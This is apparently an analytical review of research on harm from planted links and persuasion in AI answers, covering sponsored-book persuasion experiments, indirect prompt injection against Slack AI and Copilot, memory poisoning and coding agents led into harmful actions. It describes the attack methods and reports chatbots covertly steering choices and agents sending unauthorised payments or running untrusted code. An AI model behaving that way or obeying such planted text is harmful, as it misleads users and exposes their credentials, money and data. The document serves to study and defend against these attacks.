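The closest large-scale experiment to such a test involved books rather than passwords. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

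Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. In the search placement version, an ordinary search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. In the chat placement version, a chatbot showed books in a carousel, with the sponsored one first, and gave each book its original description. In the persuasion version, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A labelled version added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and a concealed version added instructions to hide the persuasion. Five models powered the chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results didn't differ significantly between them.

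| Version (all figures in percent) | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Named books that were sponsored, among those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4 | 11.7 | 24.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat placement | 26.8 | 10.7 | 37.6 | 3.6 |
| Persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 80.1 | 17.9 |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5 | 39.9 | 87.3 | 35.1 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 68.0 | 9.5 |

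The detection score comes from two questions that participants answered after choosing. The first was whether the system had seemed biased or had steered them. Anyone who said no scored zero. Anyone who said yes picked the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Each version's figure is the average over everyone who used it, so it is roughly the product of the two columns before it (for persuasion, 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179).

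The score for persuasion is low mainly because 78 percent of people reported no bias. Those who did report it were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted. But with search placement, people who reported bias named sponsored books little more often than chance, so many were probably just suspicious of shopping sites in general. The share who reported bias under concealed persuasion, 14.6 percent, wasn't significantly higher than with search placement, but most of the books they named were sponsored, so some of them had noticed real bias.

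Even with a warning and visible labels, 60 percent of people reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion announced in advance didn't count as bias. If so, the score of 35.1 understates how many people knew about the promotion. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels than without them, a gap that could be due to chance. An operator who marked suspicious recommendations instead of removing them might therefore protect few people.

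People didn't seem to mind being steered, either. They rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuading chatbot and chat placement, compared with 3.85 with the search engine, so an operator that relied on complaints to detect steering would have noticed nothing unusual.

### Placing a recommendation and arguing for it

Chat placement brought the share of sponsored choices to about 7 points above chance, and persuasion, where the model argued for the sponsored book, brought it to about 41 points above. The model's argument influenced people's choices, but the conversational format added little, since the difference between search placement and chat placement wasn't statistically significant.

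To find out how the chatbot argued for sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues compared its descriptions of sponsored and other books in the same conversation. With chat placement, the descriptions barely differed. With persuasion, the sponsored descriptions were on average 67 words longer. They were also 96 percentage points more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language and 65 points more likely to tie the book to the reader's tastes. The chatbot also played down the other books. It was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to them and 42 points more likely to give them a flat description that offered no reason to read them.

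Conversations in which the chatbot played down the other books more were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and some readers who were easier to persuade may also have prompted those tactics. Consistent with the pattern, when the chatbot had to hide its aim, it wrote fewer flat descriptions of the other books, personalised less and persuaded fewer people.

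Outright false claims about the sponsored books were rare, and only 3 points more common than for the other books. Plausible claims that nobody could check against the catalogue were 43 points more common for the sponsored books. Checking such an answer for errors would therefore miss most of the persuasion, just as accuracy tests miss a planted link.

The planted links in the POISONCRAFT tests look more like placement than persuasion. In the Tibbs example, GPT-4o-mini's answer included no reason to visit the added address, and the "help page" in the VPN case comes with only a little more encouragement. If the book results carry over, links like these will attract far fewer people than recommendations backed by persuasive text.

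The comparison is imprecise because the sponsored book competed with the others in the carousel, while the help page may be the only link in the answer. An attacker would also find it harder to get the model to argue for the link. In the experiment, the operator's instructions to persuade applied to the whole conversation and to every book the chatbot described. A planted document doesn't have that much control over the model, and none of the POISONCRAFT tests measured whether the model would argue for the link.

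Products may be an exception, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually presents its product recommendations as its own preference. A seller who gets a product into such an answer may have to supply less of the argument for buying it.

### What a free book leaves out

Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so the 61.2 percent doesn't measure how many people would follow a recommendation they didn't need, such as a link they could ignore.

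The sponsored books were also as good as the rest. All the books came from readers' lists of the best of the decade, and the software picked the sponsored ones at random. A reader who took the chatbot's advice lost nothing and had little reason to be on guard.

Participants also cared little about their choice. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them one dollar instead of the book, and between 61 and 70 percent took the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot with two dollars, almost everyone took the money. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between the versions, which Salvi and colleagues took as a sign that the persuasion had created real conviction. It may equally be that most people had no strong feelings about any of the books. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5 percent or so of participants in each persuasion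 version switched from the book to the dollar.

Someone who types a work password into a web page risks much more than someone choosing a book, and also sees warning signs that the book chooser doesn't. The address bar shows an unfamiliar domain, and a password manager that knows the real login page won't offer to fill in the false one. These signs may stop some people who would have taken the book. The experiment can't show how many, because its participants never faced a decision like whether to log in on an unfamiliar page.

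### A security assistant that gave bad advice

A much smaller study did involve security. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were trying out a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each had to set up a work-from-home laptop (a Windows system running inside a web page) by completing five tasks on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so the harmful model advised some participants on each topic.

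Eight people followed all the bad advice they received, four followed some of it, and three followed none. Nobody reported suspecting a deception. The sample is too small to give a good estimate of how common such behaviour is. Twelve of the 15 people (80 percent) followed at least some of the bad advice, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 96 percent. The reported counts also don't quite agree. Lit and colleagues report that participants completed 16 of the 30 altered tasks using bad advice, but the eight people who followed it in both of their tasks would account for all 16, leaving none for the other four. The 16 may leave out tasks that people didn't finish.

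As with the labelled books, noticing that something was wrong didn't reliably change what people did, and many participants followed advice they didn't believe. Judging from their ratings and comments, they distrusted the altered chatbot in 17 tasks and trusted it in 11, while they trusted the sound chatbot in 34 tasks and distrusted it in 8. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway, having never configured a firewall.

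People were better at spotting bad advice when they knew the topic. Five of the six people whom the altered chatbot advised on screen locks distrusted it, because they could see why a work laptop shouldn't stay unlocked. Most people also doubted the advice to leave the disk unencrypted. But four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is wrong but sounds like extra protection. The exception was passwords, which everyone uses. Most of the people who got the bad advice still made weak ones, perhaps because the chatbot told them that long passwords were outdated.

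Correct directions made the altered chatbot more convincing. In a pilot with three people, the chatbots sometimes sent users to the wrong place in the Windows menus, which lowered trust in everything else they said. Lit and colleagues therefore trained both models to give accurate directions. In the main study, one participant rejected the advice to disable the screen lock but raised their trust rating from 2 to 3, apparently because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting. Lit and colleagues conclude that people tend to confuse accurate instructions with sound advice.

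In the VPN case, the correct steps could do the same for the link that follows them. The study by Lit and colleagues is the most direct evidence for this idea so far, but that evidence is an impression from a handful of people. The study didn't compare two groups who got the same advice, one with correct directions and the other with wrong ones.

The study also differs from reference injection in that the advice itself was bad, and someone who understood screen locks could recognise that. In the employee's case, the steps are correct, so knowing about passwords won't help her spot the planted link. But Lit and colleagues suggest that anti-phishing training may have prepared people better for a suspicious link than for a compromised chatbot, though they didn't test this.

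The set-up probably made people more likely to comply. The task descriptions told them to ask the chatbot and act on its advice, they had no internet access to check it with, and the laptop contained nothing of their own. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee whose company expects her to use its chatbot is under similar pressure. That may be true of the instructions, but an employee can usually check with a colleague.

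### How often people open links in AI answers

A planted link does no harm to someone who never opens it, and browsing records suggest that most people rarely open links in AI answers. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions from the desktop browsing of American households between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4 percent of these sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. Three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website during the ten months.

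The 5.4 percent is a share of all sessions, many of which probably had no link to open because ChatGPT answered some questions without searching the web. The rate among sessions with links must be higher. But one session can contain several answers, which makes the rate per answer lower. The monthly figure rose from about 2.6 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent while OpenAI was opening web search to more users.

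People click even less on the sources in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an overview. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they repeated the searches in April to see what the overviews contained and recorded at most three sources for each. An earlier report on the same data, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), found that 88 percent of overviews cited three or more sources, so a single planted link would usually get only part of that 1 percent.

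One reason for the low rates is that the AI answer often leaves people with nothing to look up. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this in January and February 2026 with a browser extension that hid Google's AI overviews from some users. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked ordinary results 0.61 times per search with it hidden and 0.38 times with it visible, a fall of 38 percent. In a July seminar abstract, Agarwal (2026) put the fall at 39.8 percent. Clicks on sponsored links didn't change, perhaps because shoppers still have to visit a shop's website to buy something.

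The ChatGPT data fit this explanation. An outside visit accompanied 13.6 percent of sessions when most of the other sites a household visited around the session were developer or technical sites, and 9.5 percent when most were consumer brand sites. Shi and colleagues couldn't see the questions people asked, but they suggest that visits persist where the user needs a website to complete a transaction or use a tool. The name of the actor who played Tibbs answers the question completely, so few people would open a link after reading it. An employee who has to reset a password must go to a web page anyway, so she is probably more likely to click.

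The best available comparison for a company assistant is a search tool inside a single trusted site. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in October and November 2024. For 10,922 of them, the site's search page showed an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. These readers clicked a cited article as their next step after about 14 percent of their searches. The students observed by Ouyang and Narechania clicked ChatGPT's references at a similar rate.

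All the links in the Post's answers led to its own articles, and its readers had come to the site to read articles. An outside address in a company assistant's answer might look out of place and get fewer clicks. Employees might instead assume that anything the assistant links to is safe, and not look at the address.

### From exposure to harm

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many people a planted link would harm:

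harmed = N × e × c × s

Here N is the number of questions people ask, e the share of answers that contain the planted link, c the share of people shown the link who open it, and s the share of those who then enter a password or install something. The click data don't cover what people do after they reach the site, so s is an assumption in every case below.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
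| Answers with the link (e) | 2.87% | 10% (assumed) | 32% |
| People who open it (c) | 1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| Visitors who enter a password or install something (s) | 5% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 53% (assumed) |
| People harmed per 100,000 questions | 1.4 | 108 | about 2,400 |

In the middle case, the calculation is 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.054 × 0.20 = 108.

The low value of e is the success rate OpenAI reported for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, and using it assumes that the retriever always fetches the planted document. Its high value is POISONCRAFT's rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The values of c come from Google's overviews, ChatGPT and The Washington Post. The high value of s comes from Lit and colleagues, who counted 16 out of 30 tasks among people who were told to do what the chatbot advised.

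The high estimate is about 1,700 times the low one. Each of the three rates differs by a factor of 10 to 14 between the two estimates, so even after knowing one of them exactly, the high estimate would still be more than 100 times the low one. Two of the three rates in the middle column are assumptions, so that column isn't a best guess.

The rates may also depend on one another. People who open a link because they are curious or need help may be more willing than the average user to type in a password, while those who open it because they doubt the answer may be less willing. The value of c describes ordinary links, which usually appear several to an answer, so the rate could be higher for a planted link that appears alone and lower for one among five.

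For a company, the chance that at least one person gives away a password matters more than the expected number of stolen passwords. Suppose 50 employees ask how to reset their VPN passwords, half the answers contain the planted link, and 20 percent of those who open it enter their password. If 14 percent open the link, each question has a 1.4 percent chance of ending in a stolen password (0.5 × 0.14 × 0.20), and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51 percent. That chance falls to about 24 percent if 5.4 percent open the link, and to 5 percent if only 1 percent do. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently and that nobody reports the link before the last of them asks.

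## Harm through workplace assistants

A planted link can do more damage in a company assistant than in a public chatbot. The employer provides the assistant, so its answers carry some of the employer's authority. That authority can matter even when people have doubts. Lit and colleagues saw participants follow security advice they didn't believe, from a chatbot they had been instructed to use.

Many people can also add to or edit the documents that a company assistant searches. The VPN attacker edited the wiki, but a support ticket, a shared drive or an email might have worked too. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury (2024) showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, read emails and Teams messages from outside the company and didn't distinguish them from internal ones. Anyone who knew an employee's address could therefore add a document to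 those Copilot searched when answering her questions. Such an email affects only its recipients, though, while a wiki page can affect everyone in the company.

A single click can also expose company data, because the assistant can open the employee's mail and files. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis published in June 2026. When the victim clicked a prepared link, Copilot followed a command hidden in it and searched her mailbox and files, without her typing anything.

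Some of these harms are observed, meaning that real attackers or sellers have attempted them. Others are demonstrated, meaning that researchers have made them work in a test. The rest are only plausible, meaning that each step seems possible but nobody has shown all the steps working together.

### Phishing links in Slack and Copilot

The best-documented cases of phishing links in workplace assistants are demonstrations. An early example is PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2024). Slack AI answered questions using a company's chat messages, including messages in public channels the user had never joined. PromptArmor created a public channel with the attacker as its only member and posted an instruction there. When another user asked about a colleague's messages, Slack AI replied with a link to log in again, which led to the attacker's site.

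In a second version, the link also contained a secret key that the user had stored in a private channel, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI cited only that private channel, so checking the citation would have led the user back to her own message. In the phishing version, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

Slack first told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behavior. It announced a fix one day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* (2024). The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. PromptArmor expected that attackers would no longer need one once Slack AI began reading uploaded files, but it had finished testing before that change.

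Red Hot Cyber describes a case from October 2025 in which a user asked Copilot to summarise a planted file, and Copilot drew a diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The diagram's link sent data from the user's emails to the attacker's server.

In these cases, the user got a link instead of the answer she wanted, or had to click one to see it. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (2026), by the security company Permiso, describes an attack closer to reference injection. Permiso added instructions for Copilot to the end of an email and then asked Copilot for a summary. Copilot refused when the email contained little else. When the email also contained longer, ordinary business text, Copilot in Teams wrote a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end. That text could be a fake security alert with a link. An attacker could also hide the instructions from the person reading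 the email.

Outlook's summary button sometimes ignored the instructions and sometimes followed them in part, while the chat pane beside the email was usually more cautious. An employee would have little reason to expect a difference, since both are called Copilot. Permiso gives no success rates. Microsoft reproduced the problem in January 2026 and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March.

Permiso argues that people are less suspicious of a summary in the assistant's own panel than of an email. In Underhill (2026), *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Permiso's Andi Ahmeti calls this added credibility the most interesting finding. Permiso didn't test how employees reacted, so the claim is an impression.

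### Where the VPN link could lead

Suppose the employee types her password into the false help page. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes what an attacker could do next with her account. The attack it describes was a controlled test, as IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* reports. The testers used Copilot in an employee's account to identify important people in the company and to draft a phishing message to the chief executive in the employee's writing style. After taking over the chief executive's account, they asked Copilot about recent financial activity and found a payment of $247,500 awaiting final approval. They then used Copilot to help draft an email asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank account.

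Real thieves follow a similar path from stolen logins to company money. Microsoft has observed a group it calls Storm-2755 using stolen credentials to look for payroll and human resources processes in Canadian organisations. But no documented theft appears to have begun with a planted link in a workplace assistant's answer. The full path from the wiki page to the stolen money is therefore only plausible, although each stage has been demonstrated or observed.

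The help page could instead offer a download, such as a fake VPN update. If the employee installed it, the attacker's software would run on a work computer that can reach the internal network. This harm is also only plausible for people using a workplace assistant, although a malware campaign in May 2026 involved public AI services and researchers have made coding agents run untrusted code.

An attacker can divert a payment without anyone clicking a link. Bargury sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier, and Copilot gave those details to an employee who asked how to pay that supplier. The email also influenced which source Copilot cited. PaymentsJournal covered the demonstration, and Zenity Labs reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added it as a case study. Unlike reference injection, this attack makes the answer false, but an accuracy test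 would miss it unless the test included a question about that supplier.

Criminals already attempt payment fraud on a large scale by email. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that combined fake executives, vendor branding and invented invoices. An employee may be less suspicious of an assistant's answer than of such an email, because she asked for the bank details herself.

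### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

The remaining possible harm is a biased purchase. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a chief financial officer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, which also sends the assistant an instruction to remember a particular company. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. It strongly recommends that company, and the officer's firm signs a contract worth millions.

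The example comes from a February 2026 study of what Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and counted over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

Each button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as the reader expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Many assistants save facts and preferences about their users and apply them in later conversations. If the assistant saves this instruction, it can influence answers until the reader finds it in the settings and deletes it.

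This method may avoid some defences against planted documents, because the assistant receives the prefilled request as a message from the user rather than as outside material. The link also leads to the assistant's real website, so its domain looks harmless.

All the companies were real businesses seeking promotion, and Microsoft found no thieves among them. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way for websites to get more citations in AI answers. One of the prompts promoted a security vendor. Microsoft warns of a further harm that is only plausible: an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post in the site's comments, so criminals could exploit a memory that a business had planted.

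The study shows that companies are trying to plant memories. Using a fictional website, Microsoft also showed that a click could add the site to an assistant's saved memories. But Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the real buttons, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any later recommendation changed. It counted distinct prompts, not emails, so the total doesn't show how many people received one. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. The effect of these attempts to bias purchases is therefore unknown.

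### How often a planted memory takes hold

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured some of what Microsoft did not. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make an assistant that processed them save a false memory about its user. They then tested, in a new conversation without the document, whether the system would retrieve such a memory and whether the model would act on it.

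The table gives results in percent for memories meant to change what the assistant says. The simple version placed the false memory in a fake user review. For the optimised version, one AI model repeatedly rewrote the instructions while another criticised its failures.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the memory, simple version | 4.2 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 79.0 |
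| Saved the memory, optimised version | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 96.2 |
| Retrieved it for a related question | 92 | 91 | 90 | 95 |
| Acted on it once retrieved, related question | 54 | 69 | 83 | 85 |
| Retrieved it for an unrelated question | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Across the six models tested, the optimised attack succeeded at all three steps in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations. Commercial goals were among the easiest to plant. The simple version, which used plain requests like those of the companies in Microsoft's study, rarely worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude. But the companies put their requests in the user's message rather than in a document, so these rates don't measure how well the buttons work.

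Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the true rate is probably lower.

In the VPN case, a memory could outlast the planted page. If the employee asked the assistant to summarise a document that made it remember the attacker's site as the company's official help page, the assistant could still suggest that site when she next asked about her password, even after the IT department had deleted the document. A random sample of answers would probably miss the memory, just as it would miss a narrow planted document. This use of memory for phishing is plausible, but Pulipaka and colleagues demonstrated only the memory part.

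A planted memory can also make an assistant leave out information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such omissions, warns that an assistant could save one line from an email or document as the user's preference for short answers and later omit a warning. In the VPN case, the omitted warning might be the IT guide's advice to enter passwords only on the company portal.

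Some attacks don't need an instruction in the planted text. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) posted ordinary-looking opinions in a simulated social network. An attacker's add-on for summarising posts picked out those opinions and had the user's agent save them. In two of the four kinds of task tested, 91 percent of GPT-5.5's later responses matched the planted opinion. But this attack is harder to carry out than one that uses a button on a website, because the user must first install the add-on.

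### Coding agents that follow the advice themselves

A coding agent writes software and can also operate other programs for its user, so it can carry out a malicious recommendation it finds without anyone clicking a link. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with websites that contain correct help followed by a harmful request.

They built 56 simulated company settings by combining eight kinds of work with seven harmful outcomes, such as leaking data, deleting files or running untrusted code. In each setting, the agent received an ordinary task, searched for guidance and was led to the attacker's site. The site gave five correct pieces of help, each of which the agent could test. The last page then presented the harmful action as a required step, citing an invented rule and a deadline. In one setting, the attacker wanted an agent handling travel expenses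 to send a payment confirmation to an outside address in the finance department's name.

The agent could always finish its task without the harmful step. Xu and colleagues counted a success only when the company's simulated server recorded the harmful action. The table shows the percentage of settings in which this happened.

| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus |
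|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, five pieces of help first | 85.7 | 67.9 | 60.7 |
| Same attack with no help first | 25.0 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Injection adapted to the page, no help first | 23.2 | 25.0 | 48.2 |

The full attack succeeded in 71.4 percent of settings on average. Each setting allowed up to two tries, so the rate for a single try is lower, but it should be at least about 36 percent because a second try can at most double the chance of success.

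With Codex, correct help raised the success rate from 25.0 to 85.7 percent. The laptop study by Lit and colleagues lacked this kind of comparison. People may react differently from these software agents, though. Xu and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as trust-like. Another possible explanation is that the harmful step looks like part of the task after five steps from the same guide.

The full attack relied on more than an offer of help. When Xu and colleagues removed its invented rule, Codex's rate fell to 12.5 percent. Removing the deadline, the threat of failure, the promised shortcut or the official branding also lowered the rate to 29 percent or less. The link in the VPN case comes with none of this pressure, so these rates can't be applied to it.

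According to Xu and colleagues' totals, all three agents sent the unauthorised letter or confirmation in all eight settings that called for one, and they ran untrusted code in 16 of 24 cases. These breakdowns may be unreliable, because Xu and colleagues also write that ZCode resisted sending such letters in almost all settings, which contradicts their total for letters.

To write the guide, the attacker also needs to know how the company's task works, what the agent will search for, and which optional feature of the company's system they can present as compulsory. A former employee or a supplier might know this, but most outsiders would have to guess.

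Xu and colleagues tested whether agents would find such guides by putting the helpful pages on the public web without the harmful step. ZCode found the right page through Bing in 46 of the 56 settings and followed it in 43. A guide written for one task can therefore reach an agent through an ordinary search engine. The harmful actions took place only in the simulation.

A newer model wasn't necessarily safer. The full attack succeeded against ZCode in 25.0 percent of settings with the older GLM-5.1 and in 67.9 percent with GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues say the older model checked more and refused more often, while the newer one carried out steps more readily. "Flash" usually denotes a smaller, faster version, so model size could also explain some of the gap.

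Xu and colleagues also tested a defence based on the action rather than the website. They told the agent to take a sensitive action only if the user had asked for it or a company rule called for it, no safer way to finish the task existed, and a permission table allowed it. With these rules, no attack on Codex or ZCode succeeded, and both agents completed every task. But none of the tasks required the harmful action, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would block a similar action that the user needed.

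## Harm through public chatbots and AI search

A company can decide which documents its assistant searches and which websites it may link to. But public chatbots and AI search fetch pages from the open web, so an attacker can reach their users by putting up a website. Some of the resulting harm has been observed outside demonstrations, although few victims are known.

### Searches that match malicious websites

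Luo and colleagues measured how often seven AI search products returned malicious websites. They began with about 24,000 addresses that three security databases had listed in 2024. They kept the sites that still worked and that reviewers confirmed were harmful, then picked 100 at random. GPT-4o turned each site's title, headings and description into five keywords, and the testers searched for those keywords.

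They rated each response by its most dangerous link. The risk was high if the answer cited a malicious site without a warning, and medium if it cited one but warned the user or identified the legitimate site. It was low if a malicious site appeared only in the list of accessed pages. The last column of the table comes from a second round, in which GPT-4o rewrote the keywords as an everyday question.

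| Product (100 searches each) | High | Medium | Low | None | High, everyday question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 21 | 31 | 44 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 8 | 57 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 11 | 49 | 29 |
| Copilot (shows no page list) | 14 | 12 | – | 74 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 10 | 59 | 18 |
| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 10 | 54 | 40 |
| All seven, in percent | 24 | 10 | 14 | 52 | 24 |

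Luo and colleagues report that 47 percent of responses were risky (their table adds up to 48) and that 34 percent cited harmful content directly. The 34 percent includes answers that came with a warning, and only 24 percent cited a malicious site without one.

Each search consisted of a malicious site's own keywords, which made that site unusually likely to be fetched, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. If one ordinary question in 1,000 matched a malicious site this well, about 1 answer in 4,000 would cite such a site without a warning. Luo and colleagues also counted piracy, gambling and adult sites as harmful, though visiting one doesn't necessarily harm the user. The products have also changed a lot since the test, which took place soon after ChatGPT Search was released in October 2024.

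ChatGPT Search fetched about three malicious pages per search, more than most of the other products, but cited only 13 percent of them in its answers. Perplexity Pro fetched fewer and cited 71 percent. As in the POISONCRAFT tests, the outcome depended heavily on what the model did with a malicious page after the retriever fetched it.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, 44 percent of responses to everyday questions were risky, compared with 48 percent of responses to keywords. They conclude that questions are safer, but nearly all of the difference came from medium-risk answers, which include a warning. The number of high-risk answers hardly changed (169 with keywords and 165 with questions), because it fell on four products and rose on Grok, Doubao and Kimi.

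A user who doubts a link might paste it into the assistant to find out more. In a third round, the testers entered 457 malicious addresses that the products had returned earlier. The responses cited the site without a warning for 72 percent of the addresses and with a warning for 9 percent. The testers entered only the address, so someone who asked whether the site was safe might get a better answer.

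### Two invented websites

In these searches, the malicious sites were already on the web. Luo and colleagues also built their own sites to see how easily an attacker could get one into an answer, and tested them on Perplexity with eight language models.

One site contained documentation for an invented cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that would send the user's secret key to the site's server. All eight models copied the code into their answers without a warning and explained where users should put their own key.

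In the other test, the researchers built an "official" site about an invented subject. About three weeks later, they built an imitation that claimed to be the official site and told readers to distrust the original. All eight models identified the imitation as official and warned against the original. The imitation also contained altered facts, and six of the models used only its version, so this test is not an example of a bad link in a correct answer.

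Neither test used search engine optimisation, the techniques that site owners use to rise in search results. But both subjects were made up, so no other pages contradicted the attacker's. An imitation of a large bank's website would have to compete with thousands of pages that link to the real one. A newly launched product or company is closer to what Luo and colleagues tested.

### The developer who lost $2,500

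Something similar to the first test had already happened in November 2024, when a developer lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) goes through the conversation, which the developer made public.

One user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the first versions were harmless. He then specified that the script had to buy through pump.fun, a popular trading platform. Pump.fun has no official service for trading by script, so third parties offer their own, and some of them are scams. ChatGPT's next version used the address of a scam service and sent it his wallet's private key, which is all a thief needs to empty the wallet. He spent several rounds fixing errors with ChatGPT before the script ran, and his cryptocurrency was gone within 30 minutes.

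The thieves had prepared for this by spreading documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites where developers look for help. In August 2025, Chen, Saba and colleagues found the operation still running under a slightly different domain.

It isn't clear how the address reached the answer. Luo and colleagues attribute the code to ChatGPT Search, in which case the system may have fetched a planted page. Chen, Saba and colleagues say only "ChatGPT" and use the case to introduce a study of what models reproduce from their training text. Deleting the page would remove the address from later answers if ChatGPT had fetched it from there, but a model that learned the address in training could keep producing it long after the page was gone.

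This case also differs from the VPN example because the employee's steps worked, while the developer's script failed several times. He still trusted it enough to run it with his private key inside. The theft succeeded without a correct answer, although one may make people less suspicious.

To find out whether the case was isolated, Chen, Saba and colleagues collected 28,570 live pages from two databases of scam sites. They had three language models write ordinary programming requests to which those pages might seem relevant. The same three models and a fourth then wrote the code, and the researchers checked the addresses in it. Across these four models from 2024, 4.24 percent of the programs contained a malicious address. Seven models from 2025 produced one for 12.9 to 47.3 percent of 1,377 requests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 having the lowest rates. These higher figures don't necessarily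 mean the newer models were worse, because all four older models had produced malicious addresses for every one of those requests. Like the keyword searches, the requests were based on scam pages, so a developer's everyday requests would lead to malicious code less often.

Some of the malicious addresses weren't in either database. One database has since confirmed and added 62 of the sites, so checking its list before then would have missed them.

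### Downloads that contain the real program

A campaign that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 is closer to the VPN case. The attackers imitated websites for free PC utilities such as HWMonitor, CrystalDiskInfo and FurMark. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026. Most visitors seem to have come from manipulated search results, but in April Microsoft saw reports that chatbots had also linked to the attackers' sites when people asked where to download a program.

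The download contained the real utility with a malicious file beside it. When the user started the utility, it loaded the file, which silently installed ScreenConnect, a remote-control tool that many IT departments use. The attackers then used ScreenConnect to install software that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's graphics card. That explains why they chose utilities popular with people who own powerful graphics cards. Microsoft warns that the attackers could use the same access to steal data or install ransomware.

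The working utility helped the attackers avoid suspicion, as the correct steps did in the VPN case. A user who wanted to check a processor's temperature got a program that did so, and had no reason to suspect the site it came from. The attackers also made the mining hard to notice by stopping it when the graphics card was busy or someone was using the computer, so a game would run as smoothly as before.

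Microsoft is cautious about the chatbot route, which it infers from observed patterns and correlated data. Part of the evidence comes from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and addresses. Its records for some of the attackers' domains contained references to chatbot conversations. Microsoft also shows a chatbot's answer with malicious links in it, but calls the example illustrative and says it doesn't point to a systemic problem with any particular AI service. This is reasonable evidence that chatbots gave out some of the links, but it doesn't show how many people followed them or how many then installed anything.

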